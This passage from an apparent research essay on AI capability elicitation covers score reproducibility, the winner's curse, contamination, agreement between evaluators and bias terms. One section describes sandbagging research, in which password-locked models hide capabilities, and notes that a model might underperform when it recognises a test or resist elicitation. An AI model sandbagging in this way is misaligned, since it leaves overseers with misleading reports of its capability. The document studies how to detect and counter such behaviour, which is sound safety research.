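FrontierMath Erdős shows how a later score can be informative without being comparable to an earlier one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced the benchmark, which consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. The model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

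GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%. Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same version of the model, but with larger budgets and various changes to the agent. Across all attempts, Astra settled five, or 7%. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of the cheapest success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
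| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts meet some of the conditions for a fair comparison. The weights and conjectures were the same, and a lucky guess can't pass Lean's checks. The five solutions therefore prove that Astra could settle at least five of the conjectures. But the budget and the number of attempts varied across conjectures, so "five out of 68" isn't a score for any defined procedure. Epoch AI repeatedly warns against reading it as a benchmark result.

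Adding up the success rates (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3) suggests that a single attempt with a larger budget would solve roughly 3.2 conjectures on average, or just under 5%. The rest of the increase to five comes from trying repeatedly and keeping the successes. A mathematician who can make several attempts also benefits from this, because Lean identifies the correct proofs, but five is too high for someone who can make only one.

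Every success on the last three conjectures cost more than $300, so the results provide no evidence that repeating the original $300 attempts would have solved them, and the known gap for that measurand is zero.

A pricing mistake in the benchmark run shows how much a score can depend on the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the software charged Astra at the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really spent $545 to $572. Astra also disproved conjecture 1 in that run, at a true cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this success from the score. Under the limit the software actually applied, the run would have counted three solved conjectures. The correction is imperfect, since Astra planned its work around a display that overstated the money it had left.

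### When the best score is partly luck

Someone looking for a reference value will try many scaffolds or prompts and keep the best result. This inflates the reference value even if every option is equally good, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that prompts with the same true performance get slightly different scores on a finite set of examples, and the highest score tends to reflect luck.

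Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks and the model has a 50% chance of solving each one, whichever prompt is used. A single score then has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The expected best score rises with the number of prompts tried.

| Prompts tried | Expected best score | Apparent gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 53% | 3 |
| 5 | 56% | 6 |
| 10 | 58% | 8 |
| 20 | 59% | 9 |

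With 20 prompts, the evaluator would typically report a false gap of 9 points, which is larger than the gain METR found from its scaffolding.

Counting a task as solved if any scaffold solves it exaggerates the reference even more. In the example above, five equally good scaffolds would together solve 97% of the tasks at least once, although each solves only half. *ReCreate* (2026) counted this way for five scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, and the five together solved 184. *ReCreate* attributes the 37 extra problems to differences between the scaffolds, but some may have been solved by chance. To find out how many, the evaluator could run the best scaffold five times and count the problems it solves at least once.

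Scaffolds do have real effects of this kind. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared two of them using Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that require reproducing scientific results. With one scaffold, the model took 41% of its answers from the code's printed output and 3% from looking at a figure; with the other, it took 21% and 31%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that scaffolds can change which tasks a model solves without changing its overall score, and that on one benchmark they also substantially changed the ranking of the models. It therefore recommends testing a model with several scaffolds and not crediting it with an advantage that appears in only one. That is a good way to learn about the model in general, but an average over scaffolds would underestimate what a user who knows which one works best could achieve.

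### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

The usual remedy for the winner's curse is to choose the scaffold on some tasks and score it on others. The AI Security Institute includes this step in a protocol for its own elicitation experiments. Researchers first establish a baseline against which to judge any improvement, decide how they will analyse the data, and run a small pilot study. They then look for gross failures, such as a tool that doesn't work, and try a range of prompts and tools. They report techniques that failed as well as those that helped.

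The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets and refers to AISI's protocol for the details. As a starting point, it suggests these sizes:

- An exploratory set of about two to five tasks, which researchers read closely to see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set with 70–80% of the tasks, on which they compare prompts, settings and scaffolds.
- An evaluation set with 20–30% of the tasks, which they use once, after all the choices are final.

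In the example with 20 equal prompts, the winner would still score about 59% on the tuning set, but its expected score on the evaluation set would be 50%, so the false gap disappears. Splitting the tasks this way also exposes scaffolds that work only because they were fitted to particular tasks. For example, if the model fails a task because it overlooks a certain file, an evaluator can add an instruction to read that file, which raises the score on that task but does little for any other.

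Setting tasks aside for tuning leaves fewer for evaluation, which makes the score less certain. If 25 of 100 tasks form the evaluation set, a score of 60% has a standard uncertainty of about 10 points, compared with 5 points for all 100. The evaluator also has to recalculate the original score on the same 25 tasks, because they may be easier or harder than the rest. The International Network notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that a large benchmark doesn't need such a large share for tuning.

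Statistical methods can also correct for selection. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes one called SIREN, whose error in a test on mathematics questions stayed below 0.1 percentage points. Such corrections require a record of the candidates and their scores, which is seldom available when strangers on the internet produce the later gain. People also tend to publish gains rather than failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced successes of AI in mathematics "a numerator without a denominator", and the same applies to published improvements in scaffolding.

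### When the answers have leaked

Contamination can raise the later score even though the weights are the same. A model that memorised some answers in training already had them during the first evaluation, but a better prompt may draw out more of them, and the increase would then look like improved problem-solving. If the later harness can search the web, the model may also find solutions published since the first test.

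The Erdős conjectures show how quickly this can happen. All 68 were open in August 2026. By 29 October, Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 as solved, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. These 17 can't serve as a reference for GPT-6 Astra, because the count includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Now that these solutions exist, a new test of the same Astra weights with web access would no longer measure the same ability, because the model could look them up. Epoch AI's own harness has no internet connection, and its collection of mathematical papers ends in 2022. For future models, Epoch AI can exclude every conjecture whose solution appeared before the model's training data ended.

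### How much a clean comparison can show

Suppose a later evaluator meets all the conditions and gets a score of 55% from a model that scored 40% in the first evaluation. Apart from sampling error, the first score was at least 15 points too low for a user with the later evaluator's tools and budget. The shortfall may be much larger, because nobody has shown that 55% is the most the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues describe their own results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit, because they did not adapt the scaffold to each benchmark.

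The later score can therefore be too high or too low to serve as an accurate reference. Luck, tuning and leaked answers make it too high, while untried techniques make it too low. Fresh tasks deal with luck and tuning, and blocking web access removes one source of leaked answers, but adding more fresh tasks would not reveal a technique that nobody has tried.

An attempt that produces no gain is even weaker evidence. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a model can appear to reach its limit because the number of steps is capped or because the harness manages its memory badly. Guidelines from METR (2024) distinguish failures by how easily more elicitation seems to fix them, which could help an evaluator judge how much performance could still improve. But METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether the kinds of failure behave as it expected.

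## Can planted capabilities and repeat evaluations by others serve as references?

If a model scores higher in a later evaluation with better scaffolding, the first score was too low by at least the difference, but the best score the model could reach remains unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a capability of known size in a model and measuring how much of it an evaluator recovers, as a laboratory does when it spikes a sample. Alternatively, several evaluators can test the same model and compare their scores, as laboratories do in a proficiency test.

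### Planting a capability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the AI counterpart of a spiked sample. They fine-tuned models to show a capability only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to elicit the capability without the password.

Eurachem's formula for spiking a sample that already contains some analyte also works here, with scores in place of concentrations. The share of the hidden capability that an elicitation method recovers is

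R = (E − L)/(P − L)

where L is the locked model's score without the password, E is its score after elicitation and P is its score with the password. If a locked model solves 20% of the tasks, solves 60% with the password and reaches 50% after elicitation, the recovered share is 30/40 = 0.75.

The password-locked model is the only candidate with a true reference value. It has already produced the higher score with the password, so the researchers know how much capability there was to find, apart from the sampling error of a finite set of tasks. A consensus of evaluators depends on what those evaluators managed to elicit.

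As with a spike, the hidden amount has to be large compared with the noise. If each score in the example comes from 100 tasks and the errors are independent, R has a standard uncertainty of 0.16. If the password raised the score only from 50% to 60%, a recovery of 0.75 would have a standard uncertainty of 0.63, too large for the estimate to be useful. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by AISI, required the password to raise a locked model's score by at least 10 percentage points. With a significance test on the same 100 questions, a 10-point rise is enough to show that a capability is hidden, but too small to measure precisely how much of it an evaluator recovers.

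### How much elicitation recovers

Greenblatt and colleagues hid capabilities in models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To elicit them, they mainly fine-tuned the locked model on correct solutions, called demonstrations.

| Task | Number of problems | Result of fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Close to the score with the password; one demonstration often recovered most of it |
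| Mathematics | 12,500 | Close to the score with the password; one demonstration often recovered most of it |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Rapid improvement, but a large gap remained |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Close to the score with the password, after a few hundred demonstrations |

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model's score stayed below its score with the password, however many solutions the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model's own correct answers. This recovered most of the coding ability, but it worked less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model and so seldom produced a correct solution to reward.

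Taylor and colleagues obtained similar results with a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task brought every locked model to full performance. Fine-tuning on tasks where the model was not underperforming did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that training on an unlocked subject was not very effective, although training on one locked subject often unlocked others. An evaluator therefore needs correct answers to tasks like those in the test, and these may not exist if the model can do something that no available expert can.

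Hofstätter and colleagues also studied the elicitation of locked capabilities in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) and released their models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a new method on those models that intervenes in a model's internal activity. The method recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B. The same method can therefore recover very different shares of the gap on models of similar size.

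How well a method recovers a hidden capability also depends on how the capability was hidden, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). On a password-locked Mistral model, five worked examples in the prompt gave 57.8% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for a light form of fine-tuning. On a version that hid the capability by another technique, circuit-breaking, the examples gave 26.8% and the fine-tuning gave 55.2%. An evaluator who chose the better method on one model would therefore have chosen the worse one for the other.

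### Whether the recovered share carries over

An evaluator wants to know how much a method recovers from an ordinary model, in which nobody has planted anything. Suppose a method recovers 90% of planted capabilities and raises a new model's score from 30% with simple prompts to 40%. If the 90% applies to this model, the full gap between the simple-prompt score and the best possible score is 10/0.90, or about 11 points, so the best possible score is about 41%. If the method recovers only half of the gap in an ordinary model, the full gap is 20 points and the best possible score is 50%. The measured 40% is too low by about 1 point in the first case and 10 points in the second, and the evaluator can't tell from the data which case applies.

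Chemists have the same problem with bound analyte, but they know the likely direction of the error because a spike is usually easier to extract than the native substance. A planted capability, however, may be easier or harder to elicit than one that nobody has elicited.

Recovering a planted capability is probably easier than recovering one in an ordinary model. In most of their experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the model to do the task well when it saw the password, so it may produce good answers more readily than an ordinary model would. The lock may also be easy to remove because it comes from a short period of fine-tuning. In an experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

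Some methods may exploit the lock. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports a method that recovered the whole planted capability and worked as well with a wrong password as with the right one. The locks evidently responded to anything resembling a password. An ordinary elicitation gap has no such lock, so this method's 100% recovery is not evidence that it would find anything in an ordinary model.

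However, prompting may recover less ability from a locked model than from one that nobody has prompted in the right way. In the multiple-choice experiment, the locked model answered badly even when the prompt contained a correct worked example, which would help many ordinary models.

Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that password-locked models test only for capabilities that a prompt could reach, not for what a model could gain from tools or scaffolding. This leaves out an important cause of low scores. An evaluator could recover every planted capability and still get a low score because the harness discards the model's reasoning after each move.

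Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate underperformance. For ordinary failures, a better test might copy the use of incurred residues in chemistry. Researchers could take a natural gap that someone has already closed and ask evaluators who don't know the solution to close it again. This would not require assuming that planted and natural capabilities behave alike. But Greenblatt and colleagues note that only a few natural elicitation failures are known, and the size of each is a lower bound. If evaluators recovered 80% of a known gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 40 points, they would have recovered only 40% of the real gap.

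### Failure to elicit and deliberate underperformance

A low score can mean that the evaluator used poor prompts or tools, or that the model concealed what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The two causes can produce the same score but need different remedies. Better tools may close an ordinary elicitation gap, but a sandbagging model could still score badly with every tool it needs.

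A higher score after elicitation does not show that a model was sandbagging. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning on a single demonstration also raised the scores of some benign models, which were not sandbagging. The demonstration may have made clear what kind of answer the test required. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training as a way to remove possible sandbagging, but warn that it produces false alarms when used to detect it.

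The cause of a bias doesn't affect its size in one evaluation, but it matters when an evaluator wants to apply that bias to another test. A weak harness will probably hold the same model back on similar tasks. Sandbagging may depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested, so the resulting bias could be large in one evaluation and absent from the next.

Password-locked models are also imperfect substitutes for models that sandbag. They follow a trained rule and need no goal or plan. Taylor and colleagues warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning, since that model might adapt to resist elicitation.

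### Several evaluators and one model

Repeat evaluations by others, the second candidate, don't require a special model. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 complex tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal (Artificial Analysis, *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on these tasks. The model scored 59% in the company's general index and 56% when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's own figure was 57.9%, according to Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models.

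The three figures are within 3 points of each other, or about two tasks. Chance could easily have spread them further apart, because the score from a single pass through 66 tasks can have a standard deviation of up to 6 points at this success rate. The agreement is partly luck unless each figure is an average of several passes.

Scores can vary widely even when one evaluator repeats the same test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of the same configuration on a different set of 95 tasks, with a language model judging the answers. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of this scatter came from the judge, which wrote new marking criteria for each run. If two evaluators each ran this test once, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so they could differ by 15 points without any difference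 in elicitation.

Two published scores may also come from the same measurement. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Of these, 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only 8 reran the other models under a single setup. If a rival developer also lists exactly 57.9% for Astra, it has probably copied OpenAI's figure, and the match provides no further evidence.

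Independent repeats are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public results for 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and found that 98.2% of them had a score from only one party. Among the combinations with scores from several parties, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the study's threshold of 5%. In a narrower comparison of 181 groups of results, in which different organisations had reported the same metric, 94 groups (52%) exceeded the threshold. The study did not account for sampling error, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

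The reasons for the differences are often impossible to trace. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the evaluation, such as the limit on answer length. None of the results from agent tests included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

### What differences between evaluators reveal

When evaluators do share their settings, a disagreement can expose a fault that none of them would have noticed alone. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer with the official published records. On one benchmark, the official records for the Pythia models contained empty answers and scores of zero. The new runs produced real answers and low but non-zero scores, so the zeros came from a technical failure.

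Government institutes have made similar comparisons. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a 2024 pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B.

| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | Prompts for the reading test |
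|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On the mathematics test, the institutes' scores initially differed by more than 5 points. By sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, they traced the difference to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way their software extracted the final answer. After the correction, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, to within 0.2 points of the American one. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original settings, they would have agreed on a score of about 90% and had no reason to look for a fault.

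The differences on the reading test came from deliberate choices. The American institute spent extra time optimising its prompts and scored 9.4 points above the British one. If the ± figures are standard errors, that gap is almost 20 times the combined uncertainty of the two scores. The ± figures evidently do not reflect the effect of the prompts, just as the scatter of results within a laboratory does not reflect its extraction loss.

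For an elicitation gap, the highest score is the best available lower bound on what the model can do, once the organiser has ruled out luck, leaked answers and prompts fitted to the test questions. A proficiency test that used the median would assign the model a value of 77.5 and report the American result as 5.2 points too high, when it should report the lower results as too low.

A later exercise by the same network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, shows how many settings can matter. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Three members ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). They used two models, called Model E and Model F in the report, and changed settings around a common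 baseline.

On Intercode, a set of 79 hacking exercises, the results were as follows:

- **Prompts.** Model F solved 56.5% of the exercises with the baseline prompt but only 50.8% with instructions to reason step by step and a worked example. Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.8%.
- **Randomness.** Raising the temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 reduced Model E's average score by about 39%. Model F was less sensitive.
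- **Repeated attempts.** Model E solved 49% of the exercises in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did so for 57%.

The first result shows that common advice can fail. Worked examples and step-by-step instructions lowered the scores of both models, even though they often help. The American result on the reading test, for instance, suggests that step-by-step instructions can raise scores. If every institute had added examples and instructions out of habit, all of their scores would have been too low.

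### Agreement on a score that is too low

Agreement among evaluators shows that the score is reproducible under similar conditions and that no evaluator made a large mistake of its own. It does not show that the score is close to what the model can do, just as laboratories that all use a weak solvent can agree on a result that is too low. Many evaluators could have run GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 and agreed on roughly 63%, although the same model reached almost 99% on another harness.

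Evaluators can share such a limitation without coordinating, because many use the same few software packages with the same default settings. In an early example from Batzner and colleagues, the model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on a large set of exam questions with one harness and 48.8% with another. Evaluators who all used the second harness would have gotten consistent results about 15 points below the first harness's score.

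The benchmark can also cause a shared error. Every evaluator who runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses the same programs to check the answers, so if one rejects a correct solution, all the scores are too low. Artificial Analysis also lists a version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but updated checking programs. Comparing different evaluators' scores on version 4.0 could not have revealed an error that the update corrected.

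Shared test environments have the same effect. In the joint exercise, an automated review of Intercode transcripts found failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but in very few easy ones. The missing connection may have made these tasks hard, or the models may have tried the internet only after everything else had failed. Seah and colleagues' comparison of success rates cannot separate these explanations, but running the same tasks with a connection could, if the evaluators also kept the models from looking up the answers.

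Even a shared check for better elicitation can become outdated. Both models in the exercise reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens, which would have justified a common limit there. AISI later found newer models that kept improving up to 50 million tokens on other cybersecurity tasks. If institutes kept the old limit for newer models, their scores could agree closely while the shared bias grew with each generation.

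As with laboratories, agreement is more informative when the evaluators use different tools. In another comparison by Batzner and colleagues, GPT-5.4 achieved the same accuracy on the CocoaBench benchmark in two agents, Codex and OpenClaw. A fault in only one agent is therefore unlikely to have lowered the score much. Both could still share a limitation, such as a time limit set by the benchmark or a technique that neither uses.

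## How large, and how uncertain, would the resulting bias term for an AI evaluation be?

When a model later scores higher with better elicitation, an evaluator can use the later score as the reference value and put the difference between the scores into Nordtest's formula for an uncorrected bias. This is not an established procedure, but the calculation below illustrates it with two published comparisons. Each later score is only a lower bound on what the model could do.

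### The calculation for GPT-4

With its basic scaffold, METR measured a success rate of 30 ± 6% for GPT-4, and with its most elaborate one 38 ± 6%. The bias of the basic score is therefore 30 − 38 = −8 percentage points. The ± figures are 95% intervals, so each score has a standard uncertainty of about 3 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard uncertainty of the bias is

u = √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points

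The errors are probably not independent, because both agents attempted the same 195 tasks. METR calculated its intervals by resampling those tasks, so the ±6 describes how much a score would change with a different selection. An easy selection would raise both scores, and that part of the error cancels in the difference. Eurachem allows for the same effect in spiking experiments by adding a covariance term when the results before and after spiking are correlated. With a correlation r between the errors, the uncertainty becomes

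u = √(3² + 3² − 2r × 3 × 3)

Nordtest's term combines the bias with the uncertainties of the result and the reference value. For r = 0 it is

u(bias) = √(8² + 3² + 3²) = 9.1 points

| Correlation r | Standard uncertainty of the bias | Bias divided by its uncertainty | Nordtest-style term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 8.2 |

The correlation hardly affects the Nordtest-style term, because most of the term is the bias itself, but it does affect whether there is good evidence of any gap. METR reports that the gain was not significant, but not how it tested this. A gain of 8 points would be non-significant only if r were below about 0.1, which would be surprising for two agents that use the same model on the same tasks. METR may have judged significance by whether the two intervals overlap, which is a weaker test than comparing the agents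 task by task.

The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty that the intervals leave out. Three of the 12 task families, all question-answering, account for 55% of the weight. If better scaffolding helps much more in some families than in others, the gain on a new kind of task could easily fall outside 8 ± 8.5 points.

### When such a term would be useful

METR can report the 38% for GPT-4 without a bias term. The term would be useful for another model that an evaluator has tested only with the basic scaffold. Suppose this model also scores 30 ± 6% on the same tasks, and the evaluator assumes it has the same gap as GPT-4.

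| Treatment | Reported result (k = 2) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add the bias to the uncertainty | 30 ± 19% | 11% to 49% |
| Correct by 8 points | 38 ± 10% | 28% to 48% |

The upper ends of the intervals are almost the same, but the lower ends differ because Nordtest's interval is symmetric. Sampling error in the score could put the model's success rate with the basic scaffold as low as 24%, but nothing in the data supports values between 11% and 24%.

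### Adding a second comparison

On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, ARC Prize reported a best score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. The bias of the lower score is −37.2 points. Combining the two gaps as Nordtest combines several reference materials gives the following figures:

- mean gap: (8 + 37.2)/2 = 22.6 points
- root mean square: √((8² + 37.2²)/2) = 26.9 points
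- standard error of the mean: (37.2 − 8)/2 = 14.6 points

Two values leave one degree of freedom, so the 95% value of Student's t is 12.7. The interval for the mean gap is therefore 22.6 ± 186 points, which is wider than the entire 100-point scale. If the evaluator instead used the root mean square as the uncertainty, the result for the model that scored 30% would be 30% ± 54 percentage points, or −24% to 84%.

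Even these figures depend on which of ARC Prize's scores the evaluator picks, because the two best scores come from different effort settings. At low effort on both harnesses, the gap is 80.5 points, and using it would raise the root mean square to 57.

The gaps ARC Prize measured at six effort levels are not independent, because they share one model, one set of puzzles and one pair of harnesses. They resemble six portions of the same liver more than six different animals. Counting them separately and adding METR's gap would give seven gaps with a mean of 47 points and a falsely narrow interval of ±21.

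The two comparisons don't seem to share a common bias. Their gaps differ by 29.2 points. Under Eurachem's test for whether two recoveries agree, the gaps would be consistent only if the ARC-AGI-3 gap had a standard uncertainty of at least 14 points. ARC Prize gives no uncertainty, but its six Provider Adapter scores all lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, so nearly all of that uncertainty would have to come from the Standard score.

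Passing the test would not justify averaging the gaps, because the scores measure different things. METR's score is the share of tasks that an agent solves, while ARC Prize's also depends on how few actions the model needs. The gaps also have different causes, since METR added tools and a second model to choose among actions, whereas the Provider Adapter harness stopped discarding the model's earlier reasoning. The mean of 22.6 points doesn't estimate the bias in either evaluation, and I can think of no reason to apply it to any other.

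### What a usable set of gaps would need

A reference set for AI evaluations would need gaps from many models in one domain, such as software tasks, all scored the same way. The models would also have to be reasonably independent, because ten versions from one developer share much of their training and may respond to a new scaffold in the same way.

In an invented example, evaluators measure the gap for ten such models and find a mean of 12 points with a standard deviation of 6. The mean has a standard uncertainty of 1.9 points, but the uncertainty for the next model's gap must also include the variation between models. The 95% interval for that gap is 12 ± 14 points, cut off at 0 because a true gap cannot be negative. The resulting range of 0 to 26 points is wide, but an evaluator could use it.

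The set would also need to record the effort behind each score, including the working days, the computing budget and the number of techniques tried. A gain of 5 points after two days of work suggests that further gains would be easy to get, while the same gain after three months suggests that the score already includes most of what current techniques can add. Without the record, users of the set could not tell these two cases apart.

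### Points, ratios or odds

The size of a gap also depends on whether an evaluator expresses it as a difference in points, a percentage increase or a change in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed.

| Scale | GPT-4 (30% to 38%) | GPT-6 Astra (62.7% to 99.9%) | Second gap as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
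| Points | 8 | 37.2 | 4.7 |
| Percentage increase | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |
| Increase in log-odds | 0.36 | 6.4 | 18 |

The scales disagree because scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%. This becomes a practical problem when an evaluator applies a gap from one model to another with a different starting score. Applying METR's GPT-4 gap to four basic scores gives these predictions:

| Basic score | Add 8 points | Increase by 27% | Add 0.36 to the log-odds |
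|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 6% | 7% |
| 30% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 60% | 68% | 76% | 68% |
| 95% | 103% | 120% | 96% |

Log-odds never produce an impossible score, but they are sensitive to small differences near 0% and 100%. Changing Astra's reference score from 99.9% to 98.6%, its result at maximum effort, would reduce the gap in log-odds from 6.4 to 3.7, so a difference of 1.3 points would remove over 40% of the gap. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds. For ARC-AGI-3, the odds are also hard to interpret because the score isn't simply the share of puzzles solved.

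Chemists choose between absolute and relative uncertainties in a similar way. Course slides from the University of Tartu recommend absolute values near the detection limit and relative ones at higher concentrations, and in general "whichever is more constant". An evaluator could likewise pick the scale on which the gap varies least between models, but two gaps from different benchmarks are far too few to identify that scale.

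The best scale may also depend on the danger. In an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause harm by acting autonomously, METR (2024) accepts that a rise from 0% to 10% should count for more than one from 70% to 80%. Log-odds have roughly this property: going from 1% to 10% adds 2.4, and going from 70% to 80% adds only 0.5. But METR points out that an agent that gathers resources must complete dozens of routine tasks in a row. If it needs ten independent successes, increasing its success rate on each task from 70% to 80% raises its chance of completing the chain from 3% to 11%, while at 10% it has practically no chance. For an attacker who needs only one success in many attempts, the gain at low success rates matters more.

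METR's protocol uses yet another scale, the length of task that an agent can handle. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering times four times as long as the one before. The average success rates on the levels add up to a number L, and the horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's example agents has success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0% on seven levels. These add up to L = 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. Suppose better elicitation adds 8 points on each of the four levels from 80% down to the first 0%. L rises to 3.66 and the horizon to 2.7 hours. The average success rate rises by less than 5 points, but the horizon grows by 56%. Equal gains in L always multiply the horizon by the same amount, so it is natural to express a gap in horizon as a factor.

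Some researchers express the gain from elicitation as the amount of extra training computation that would produce the same improvement. According to the AI Security Institute, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. This makes gains on different benchmarks easier to compare, but to correct a score, an evaluator has to convert the factor back into points, which requires knowing how scores on the evaluation's tasks rise with training computation.

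### Reporting the direction as well as the size

A true elicitation gap shifts scores in one direction, so an evaluator should report its sign and size, not just a root mean square. For the model that scored 30%, the evaluator could write "30 ± 6% with the basic scaffold; estimated gap 8 ± 8.5 points, from one other model". A reader can then add the gap, replace it when better data appear, or reject it as irrelevant to the new model.

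Readers who mainly want to know whether a model could exceed some threshold need only an upper limit on its score. After the 8-point correction, the model's score is 38% with a standard uncertainty of 5.2 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is 38 + 1.645 × 5.2, or about 47%. This limit accounts for sampling error and the gain that METR found for GPT-4, but not for techniques that METR did not try.

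Measured differences can still be negative, either by chance or because the new scaffold is worse. Evaluators estimating a particular scaffold's average gain have to keep these results. If the scaffold has no effect and each comparison has a standard uncertainty of 4.2 points, discarding every negative difference would leave an apparent average gain of 3.4 points.

### Whether past gaps predict the next one

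A correction estimated from earlier models assumes that the next model will respond to elicitation as they did. The University of Tartu warns that a bias in pesticide measurements found with one apple variety may differ in size, and even in sign, with another. AI models change much more between generations than apples do between varieties, and the AI Security Institute says current elicitation methods transfer poorly across models and tasks.

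The bias could shrink or grow with newer models. It could shrink because developers can train new models to do things that older models needed a scaffold to do, such as planning their work or checking their answers, and the scaffold then adds little. METR's results fit this, since OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's score far more than METR's scaffolding did afterwards. But newer models gain more from a larger computing budget, as the AI Security Institute found for cyber tasks, so the bias from testing with a fixed budget may grow.

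A gap is the difference between a default setup and a better one, so it also changes when the better setup becomes the default, as often happens. ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses. An evaluator who adopts the Provider Adapter as the default should not keep adding 37 points for the change from the Standard harness.

A benchmark's maximum score also limits the gap it can show between harnesses. A model that scores 95% on the Standard harness can gain at most 5 points from any other, even if the other harness would greatly improve its performance on harder puzzles. Its small gap can't be used to predict the gap on a new benchmark where scores start near zero.

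METR's 2024 result would have predicted Astra's score poorly. Adding 8 points to the Standard score of 62.7% gives a prediction of 71%, and making the adjustment on the log-odds scale gives the same figure, but the model reached 99.9%. This is a harsh test because the tasks and the kind of improvement both differed, but an evaluator facing a new benchmark may have nothing closer to use.

A better test would stay within one domain. For each new model, evaluators would predict the gap from earlier models, measure it, and count how often the result fell inside the predicted interval. METR has begun to collect suitable data. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists research on how different scaffolds affect its time-horizon measurements. The report also lists a correction to a modelling error, and evaluators have to recalculate old gaps when such corrections change the scoring.

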